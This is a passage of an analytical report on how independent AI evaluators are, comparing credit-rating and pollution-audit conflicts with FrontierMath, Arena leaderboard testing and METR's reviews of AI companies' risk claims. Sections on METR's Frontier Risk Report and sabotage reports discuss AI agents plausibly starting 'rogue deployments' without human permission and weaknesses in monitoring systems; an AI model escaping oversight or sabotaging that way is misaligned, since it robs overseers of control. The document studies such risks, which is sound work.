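Issuers paid for ratings of both mortgage securities and corporate bonds, so fees alone cannot explain why the mortgage securities did so much worse. One difference was access to information. Moody's and S&P rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay, because they can use its published accounts. Mortgage securities did not come with enough public information for this, so an issuer could avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding the details and going to another agency. AI companies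 have similar power over evaluators who need to test a model before its release.

Pressure to bring in business can also affect some staff more than others. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's 2011 study of one agency's ratings of bundled debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Independence from the sales side of a business may therefore matter even inside an evaluator.

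A strong concern for reputation does not guarantee accuracy either. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that after the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform that followed the crisis, rating agencies gave lower corporate ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative. The researchers think the agencies were protecting themselves from blame. An AI evaluator with the same worry might exaggerate weak signs of danger, which would make its warnings easier to ignore.

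### What legal separation achieves

In Gujarat, legal separation did little to make audits accurate while plants could hire, pay and replace their auditors. The auditors had their own companies, qualifications and licences, yet roughly two-thirds of violations never appeared in their reports. Separation did make the reform possible, because a regulator can assign an outside firm to a different factory but can't easily reassign a factory's own employees.

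The rise in S&P's ratings was much smaller, although it isn't measured on the same scale. Investors could compare the agencies' ratings with each other, with the company's accounts and eventually with whether the company repaid its debt. Before the experiment, nobody routinely compared a Gujarat auditor's readings with anything. Evaluators that depend on the companies they evaluate can probably slant their reports less when other people can check them.

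The effect of reputation also depends on whose opinion the inspector needs. A rating agency needs investors to believe it, whereas a Gujarat auditor mainly needed factories to hire it. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, but this was clearly not enough to keep auditors honest. An AI evaluator needs people to trust its findings and companies to work with it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI auditor may believe that continued access depends on favourable findings. Losing access could be worse than losing a fee, because another funder can replace the money but only the company can provide the unreleased model.

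Some reformers would not let the evaluated company choose its evaluator. Lardner, writing for the think tank Demos, proposed an independent office, funded by a fee on securities transactions, that would assign rating agencies at random. For AI, *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor.

Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 34 to 42 audit firms worked in the experiment each year. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for, say, biological dangers, and choosing randomly between two of them would not change much. New evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems. Where auditors face this problem, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year. Pooled payment would be easier to copy because it works even with a single evaluator.

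### Could someone re-check an AI evaluation?

The re-checks in Gujarat were possible because the auditors measured something physical by a standard method. A second team could take a sample from the same pipe or chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Pollution varied from day to day, but an honest auditor's errors should roughly cancel out over many readings, while a dishonest auditor's would keep favouring the plant.

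Some AI evaluations are even easier to repeat than pollution audits, because a second team can run the same tasks on the same version of a model, whereas a factory's emissions will have changed by the next visit. The first evaluator would have to keep the tasks, the harness, the computing limits, the scoring rules and the full record of the model's answers so that the second team could use the same method. A central fund could pay for re-checks of a random fifth of results, as in Gujarat, without anyone knowing in advance which ones.

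Tests that rely on expert judgement are harder to re-check. If specialists disagree about how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, a second panel would show how much expert opinion varies, but not which opinion is right.

A larger difference is that the Gujarat auditors measured the pollution that the regulator wanted to reduce, whereas AI safety tests measure only a stand-in for harm. Re-running a test can reveal that an evaluator invented, misread or selectively reported its results, but not that the test was too easy or measured the wrong danger. A second evaluator would need to design its own tests to find those flaws, and the two evaluators' results would then no longer be directly comparable.

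The engineering colleges arrived at factories unannounced, with the regulator's backing. Anyone re-checking an unreleased AI model would usually need the company's permission, and the company would know when the test took place. Checks after release usually don't need permission, but they cover only the public version, with its safeguards in place.

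## AI benchmarks that the tested companies funded or could try in private

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Outsiders can often run the same benchmark on the same model as the company that built it, so readers can compare the two results directly. Safety evaluations rarely allow this, because evaluators often design their own tests, keep dangerous details secret or work with a model that nobody else can use. The clearest comparisons come from tests of ability. Two are especially useful here: a mathematics test that OpenAI paid for, and a public leaderboard where companies could try models in private.

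### A mathematics test with an undisclosed funder

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it, and Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve. A computer checks the answers, so scoring leaves little room for judgement.

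Epoch AI did not mention at first that OpenAI was paying for its FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see every problem, and every solution except 50 that Epoch planned to hold back. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

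Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch then disclosed the funding, but not who owned the problems or who could see them. It explained those terms in January 2025, by which time Fortune (2025) was describing "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was funding the project. Epoch's contract allowed it to tell them this, but it told only those who asked, as its director admitted in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025).

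OpenAI had only verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, according to The Decoder. A company that kept such a promise could still raise its score by using the problems to choose between versions of a model.

### Two scores for o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath in a test OpenAI ran itself. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model itself on held-back problems. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%, according to a news report carried by BusinessGhana.

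The two tests differed in several ways, including computing power, so the exaggeration may be less serious than it looks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have let the model work for longer or given it a better harness. Epoch's limits may also have been too tight for some models. In November 2025, Epoch raised its token limit tenfold because models were increasingly running into it.

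The public version of o3 was also a different model, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs its own reasoning benchmarks and had tested o3 before its release. The foundation said that the public version was tuned for chat and other products, and that every released setting used less computing power than the version it had tested. The released o3 also did significantly worse on the foundation's tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. This supports OpenAI's explanation that it had adapted the released model for speed and everyday use.

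Third, OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290, but this difference probably can't explain the whole gap. The released o3 scored about 10% on Epoch's set, which means it solved roughly 29 problems. If Epoch's set included all 180 of OpenAI's problems, o3 solved at most about 29 of those 180, or 16%.

OpenAI never released the version it tested in December, so outsiders can't measure how much each difference contributed. OpenAI may well have obtained the 25% score honestly, but the score was a poor guide for customers, who could not use the model that achieved it.

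### Did access to the answers help?

Epoch later looked for signs of bias by comparing how OpenAI's models did on problems whose solutions the company had and on problems whose solutions it didn't have. By then FrontierMath included 50 research-level problems (Tier 4) in addition to the original 300 (Tiers 1–3). The results come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and exclude the few problems Epoch had made public.

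| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what cheating would produce. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch found neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro statistically significant. But with only 53 held-back solutions, a rough 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from −5 to 25 points, so access could have helped a lot or not at all.

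The held-back problems in Tier 4 may also be easier than the others, which would hide any advantage gained from access. A fairer test would be to give the same two groups of problems to another company's model. If its scores showed the same gap, the gap would be due to differences between the two groups of problems.

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected to how Epoch had planned to hold problems back, because OpenAI would still own and see the questions and would lack only the solutions. A company with OpenAI's money could hire mathematicians to solve 50 problems. Epoch was stricter with Tier 4, keeping both the questions and the solutions of 20 problems from OpenAI.

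Many FrontierMath problems also contained errors that had no obvious connection to OpenAI's funding. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). A fully independent benchmark could have had the same errors, but OpenAI's ownership may have made them harder to find because Epoch could not freely show the problems to outside reviewers.

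### Epoch's new rules

In June 2025 Epoch's director wrote that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models. Epoch promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and give AI companies fair access to them. It also promised to disclose each benchmark's funders to every contributor, and to name them publicly when it released the benchmark.

Epoch followed these rules with a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, launched in July 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch alone owns the benchmark and will sell anyone the programs that check proposed solutions. At launch OpenAI was the only buyer, so access was unequal even though the offer was open to everyone. A buyer can let its model try a problem many times in private and announce only a success. This is less misleading than it would be on an ordinary test, because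 a correct solution to an unsolved problem is a discovery however many attempts it took.

Epoch still works for companies whose models it tests. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists work in 2026 for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI. Most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The list gives no amounts for the company contracts, so readers can't tell how much income Epoch would lose if OpenAI stopped hiring it. Epoch also invests some of its funds in a diversified portfolio that includes AI and semiconductor stocks.

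An evaluator paid by an AI company can still publish an unflattering result. In July 2025 xAI paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish its findings. It reported that Grok 4 had solved 2% of the 48 Tier 4 problems. Technical faults had affected 8 of them, and Epoch generally counted those as wrong, a choice that did not favor xAI. This is only one case, but the terms were much better than those for FrontierMath, when Epoch had needed its client's permission to name the client.

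### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena and now called Arena, began as a project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, excluding ties.

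A company could enter several unreleased versions of a model on Arena under false names and make only one public, although it can't choose the questions or the judges. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 such variants in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories.

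A company that tests several variants and publishes the best score can raise its published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose it tests ten such variants, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each variant has about a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 15 points above its true level, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. The best score therefore has about a 50% chance of being at least 15 points too high, and on average it is about 15 points too high.

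The excess grows with the number of variants, but more slowly each time, and it is proportional to the random error.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess in the best score, random error of 10 points | Same, random error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

This is a small-scale form of publication bias, since every vote is honest but readers don't see the other scores. In a test for dangerous abilities, a company could instead publish the lowest of ten scores, making its model look 15 points less capable than it is. Reporting the highest score is misleading in an advertisement but would be the cautious choice in a safety report.

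Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The gap between the two different versions may partly reflect a real difference in quality.

### Arena's reply

Arena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' scores were within the normal margin of error. But a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that error. The margins in the experiment were about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 10, as in the example.

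Arena had a better objection to the paper's simulation, in which private testing added far more. It said that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The paper also gives two figures for the simulated gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, which can't both be right. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This matches the last row of the table if the random error is 5 points, which is plausible with more votes.

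Arena also argued that the excess disappears as users vote on the released model. If Arena pools old and new votes, an excess of 15 points falls to about 8 once the number of votes has doubled, and continues to shrink. But by then the company may already have received publicity for a high rank on launch day.

The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues wrote that Arena had told only some companies about private testing. Arena said its policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many variants as Arena's system could handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025. Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, employed most of the paper's authors. They disclosed this and said their own experience submitting models had prompted the study. Both sides therefore had an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check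 the arithmetic of picking the best score.

Private testing may also help a company train its models, because the tests collect users' requests along with their votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test that resembles the leaderboard. The added data brought little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI model scores ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

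Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many private variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena instead planned to label some scores "provisional" until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. The label would apply only if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, so a company that tested exactly 10, as in the example, would avoid it.

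Arena argued that helping companies find their best model is good, which is reasonable if they then release that model. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's results by using an internal version instead of the released one. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

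### Company scores and outside scores

Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that companies reported for models released between 2023 and 2025 with scores from its own runs of the test, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most matched closely, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation was rare. But GPQA is multiple-choice, which leaves a company few choices about how to run it. Matching scores also can't rule out that a model saw the questions in training, because that would raise its score in Epoch's runs too.

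On more complicated tests, the conditions can matter far more than who runs them. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with its standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The best score was 99.9% with a harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests, using a feature OpenAI had designed for the model. ARC Prize ran both tests, and the scores differed by 37 points, compared with about 15 for o3.

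OpenAI gave the 99.9% result in its announcement. ARC Prize now reports both results because the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other harness gives a better idea of what the model can do.

Forlini compared saved copies of the page and found that OpenAI also changed several scores after it first published the announcement. The reported rate at which Astra made things up went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. That tier now has 41 unpublished problems, so the first change is a difference of four problems.

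OpenAI said that results normally vary by a few points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic. But two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report gave "barely any details" about the test for made-up answers, not even the number of questions. Outsiders could see that the score had changed but could not repeat the test to check which figure was right.

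Companies' and laboratories' own reports also rarely include outside results. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Only eight of the reports included an evaluation by a third party. Comparisons with rival models were also often weak. Twenty-two reports copied at least some of the rivals' scores from elsewhere, and only eight re-ran the rivals' models under the same conditions as their own.

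## METR's reviews of AI companies' own risk claims

Outsiders can re-run a benchmark, but a company's argument that its models are safe usually relies on evidence that only the company has. Anthropic makes this argument in its risk reports, which describe the dangers its models pose and explain why it judges them acceptable. METR, the nonprofit that estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, checks some of these reports, and the *Updates* page on its website lists five reviews of them between October 2025 and November 2026.

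### METR's funding and its ties to AI companies

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI, founded METR as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. METR became a separate organisation in December 2023. It gets almost all its money from donors, including foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a little from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million in six months.

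METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, many of whom own shares in their employers. But it accepts large numbers of free tokens from the companies, and uses them for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A company that disagreed with METR could therefore raise the cost of some of METR's other work by ending its free access.

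Personal ties are harder to avoid. Barnes has written that METR needs people who might otherwise work at AI companies, because the companies' safety arguments depend on details of how they train their models. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant report. During its largest assessment of Anthropic, for example, one team member discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague who had no such conflict review that person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

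Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison is fair, and METR's rules about money do not address these ties. Seven weeks later METR publicly criticised Anthropic's account of its own progress, so the ties do not rule out unwelcome findings. They could still affect smaller choices, such as which redactions to dispute, and METR has acknowledged that its relationships with companies do affect such choices.

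### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assesses whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR considered the agents' means (the harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

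METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make those deployments highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them. METR expected this to change considerably within months.

Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem before answering. The companies also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly the technology was improving. METR did not tie the exercise to any product release, which addresses Apollo Research's objection that tests just before release miss dangers from internal use.

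METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

But the companies could also influence what readers learned by redacting or anonymising information about themselves. METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it left out some interesting supporting details without saying so.

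A company could also withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Unfavorable results could therefore go unseen, as they can when drug trials go unpublished. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether another withdrew after seeing how the review was going.

METR was unusually frank about how its need for good relationships with companies affected the exercise. It said this need had influenced the design and made METR slower to object to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful author cuts weak claims, but METR did not say whether it was as strict with flattering ones. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, although a regulator or customer might want to know which one had the weakest safeguards.

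### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, a company could develop dangerous abilities sooner than its safety staff expect.

The work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined staff numbers, surveys, the company's internal use of AI, the computing power it used for training, and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

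METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
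| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR gave two possible reasons why the figure drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

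The evidence mostly concerns well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant but notes that it may not apply to more complex work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's staff did not all agree on how to interpret the evidence.

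METR's guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave too little weight to the computing power used for research experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, who is on METR's staff:

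rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Under this formula, doubling both labour and computing doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to buy more computing for their experiments. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once the extra computing is taken into account. Part of the disagreement is about whether to attribute the gains from that computing to AI, since a company might not have bought it if AI hadn't made its researchers more productive.

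METR's access let it check more than an outsider could. In a July 2026 analysis, METR had used Anthropic's public figures on code output to try to estimate how much AI sped up the company's researchers. One version gave a range of 2.33 to 2.66 times. But AI-written code might be wordier or less valuable than human code, and METR needed internal data to find out. Anthropic had said that AI sped up its research as a whole by well under two times. Both could be right, because in Greenblatt's formula, researchers who work 2.5 times as fast with no extra computing power speed up progress by only about 1.7 times.

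### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment without METR's consent. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR disclosed at the top of the page that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

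The assessment includes a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss. The items it could not discuss include important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Anthropic explained that it removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In its October announcement about independent evaluators, Anthropic had said more generally that it kept evidence private because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It planned instead to let evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

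The explanation for the November redactions is plausible. A competitor could learn a lot from Anthropic's estimates of which research methods had worked, and helping other companies move faster could increase the danger. But the explanation also suits Anthropic commercially, and only Anthropic and METR can judge whether each redaction was necessary. METR could object publicly, but it noted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

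Anthropic also dropped part of the assessment about halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing between improving its models and making them safe. That division remains unverified, and unlike with a redaction, METR never learned the answer either.

### Anthropic's public and private risk reports

In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the speedup at less than twofold. METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speedup above twofold plausible.

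METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The estimates were too uncertain for a figure of 1.97 to show whether the true value was above or below two.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

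Anthropic's sentence may still have been literally true. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR estimated in November, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. The public report was weak because it gave readers only one side of an uncertain estimate, while the company's private account included both.

The figure of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define "dramatically accelerated progress". According to the summary in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works for METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. From the public text, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the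 threshold. The comparison takes some judgement, because METR measured acceleration against March 2024 to October 2025, which may not match the policy's baseline period.

In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had come close to the same position before the assessment appeared.

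It is not obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. Faster progress might have appealed to investors, but evidence of it was awkward because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies in September to slow down.

### METR's other reviews

METR has disputed Anthropic's reasoning more often than its conclusions about the overall level of risk. The first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and one by METR. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. It also warned that its methods at the time would not have been robust to a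 developer that tried to game the review.

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of a similar report, on the Claude Opus 4.6 model, for a review in March 2026. The company revised its report during the review, and METR (2026) published a review of each version with an explanation of the differences. METR's full review (2026) drew on outside research and METR's own tests of the model as well as what Anthropic supplied. An evaluator with its own measurements is harder to mislead, because the company has to keep its account consistent with results it doesn't control.

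In its harshest review, from May 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was low in February, but found that the company's report did not adequately support it (METR 2026). METR considered a survey in which employees estimated how much AI helped them weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and earlier METR research showing that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

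The May review had limits too. Much of Anthropic's evidence was private, and METR had seen only some of it, through other projects. METR acknowledges in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. This gave the company more power over the text in October 2026 than it had in November. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, though they changed some wording and improved part of their methodology after Anthropic commented on a draft. Letting a company comment on a review can therefore make it more accurate, and doesn't require giving the company a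 veto.

METR's earlier work for OpenAI also involved redactions. Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR had removed from its report on GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. Sato said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. The November assessment of Anthropic is harder to evaluate because the missing evidence was central to METR's reasoning.

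### Who controlled the six decisions

METR's independence varied from one project to another, mainly in what it could see and who controlled the text.

| Decision | Frontier Risk Report | October 2026 review | November 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picked METR | Four companies agreed to take part | Anthropic engaged it | Anthropic invited it |
| Who paid | Donors | Donors | Donors |
| Who set the questions and methods | METR | METR, within the scope of Anthropic's report | METR, but Anthropic dropped one check |
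| What access the company gave | Internal models and private information | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Internal data and interviews |
| Who controlled publication | METR, with company redactions and a silent exit | Anthropic could veto or redact | METR, with Anthropic's redactions |
| Who had to act | Each company decided | Anthropic decided | Anthropic decided |

METR is most independent in its funding. Its donors have no obvious reason to want a lenient report, and none of the companies can cut its budget. Some donors support METR because they worry about AI, which might bias it towards alarm. However, METR agreed in several reviews that the overall risk was low, which is evidence against such a bias.

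Companies still decide whether to give METR access. Anthropic has a partial alternative, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can ask for an outside review of a risk report. The request would then come from someone other than the managers responsible for the report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not asked for a review of the August report.

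Since October 2026, six METR employees have had company equipment, desks and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This should help them find more dangers. But Anthropic can still require some redactions, and since it began the arrangement voluntarily, it could presumably end it.

METR also can't make a company act on its findings. In 2026 its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. They later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research. They found new weaknesses at both companies. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its working systems, but METR had not verified this when it published its findings in October.

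### Reading a conclusion without its evidence

When METR writes freely about evidence that Anthropic has redacted, readers learn METR's conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. In the earlier formula, r can stay high for the conclusion, but readers lose the chance to catch METR's mistakes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that METR would reach the right conclusion in 80 of 100 such assessments. If it published all its evidence, critics might expose half of the 20 mistakes, leaving 90 conclusions, of which 80, or 89%, were right. Without the evidence, readers can be only 80% confident in each conclusion. Tadepalli could challenge METR's estimate of AI's contribution because METR published the figure and some of its reasoning. Outsiders cannot challenge the measurements that Anthropic removed.

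Many readers seem to have accepted the main finding anyway. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment led many people to expect very powerful AI sooner. That is reasonable if they trust METR's judgement, but they should consider its wide range of 1.3 to 3 as well as the headline figure of two.

Readers should be more suspicious of a refused request or a dropped check, which keeps evidence from METR, than of a redaction in what METR publishes. Anthropic has an innocent reason to keep its research methods from competitors, so readers cannot assume that redacted material is unfavourable. That reason is much weaker for withholding evidence from an evaluator that has agreed to protect confidential information. METR did say that its access had exceeded its expectations.

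A company that filters the evidence it shows a reviewer will probably do so in its own favour, so the reviewer's criticism is more convincing than its praise. METR's finding that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration is a criticism of this kind. METR's agreement that the July models posed little risk may well be correct, but it depends more heavily on Anthropic having shown METR the right evidence.

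Anthropic could let someone check METR's reasoning without publishing its own research methods. It already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. It could give the same private files to a second team with the right expertise and ask that team to reach its own conclusion before reading METR's. It could also publish the redacted evidence later, once competitors had little to learn from it.

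## Outside tests before a model's release: access, time and staff

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks and drew on internal data. Most outside tests before a release are much shorter, and the evaluator learns about the model mostly by sending it requests. Nonprofits such as METR do some of this work and commercial firms do the rest, usually in the last few weeks before the release.

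### From contract to publication

OpenAI's outside assessors begin by signing a nondisclosure agreement. According to excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, the terms of the agreement are themselves confidential. Most information stops being confidential after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. The agreement also has an exception for non-commercial research on publicly available versions of a model.

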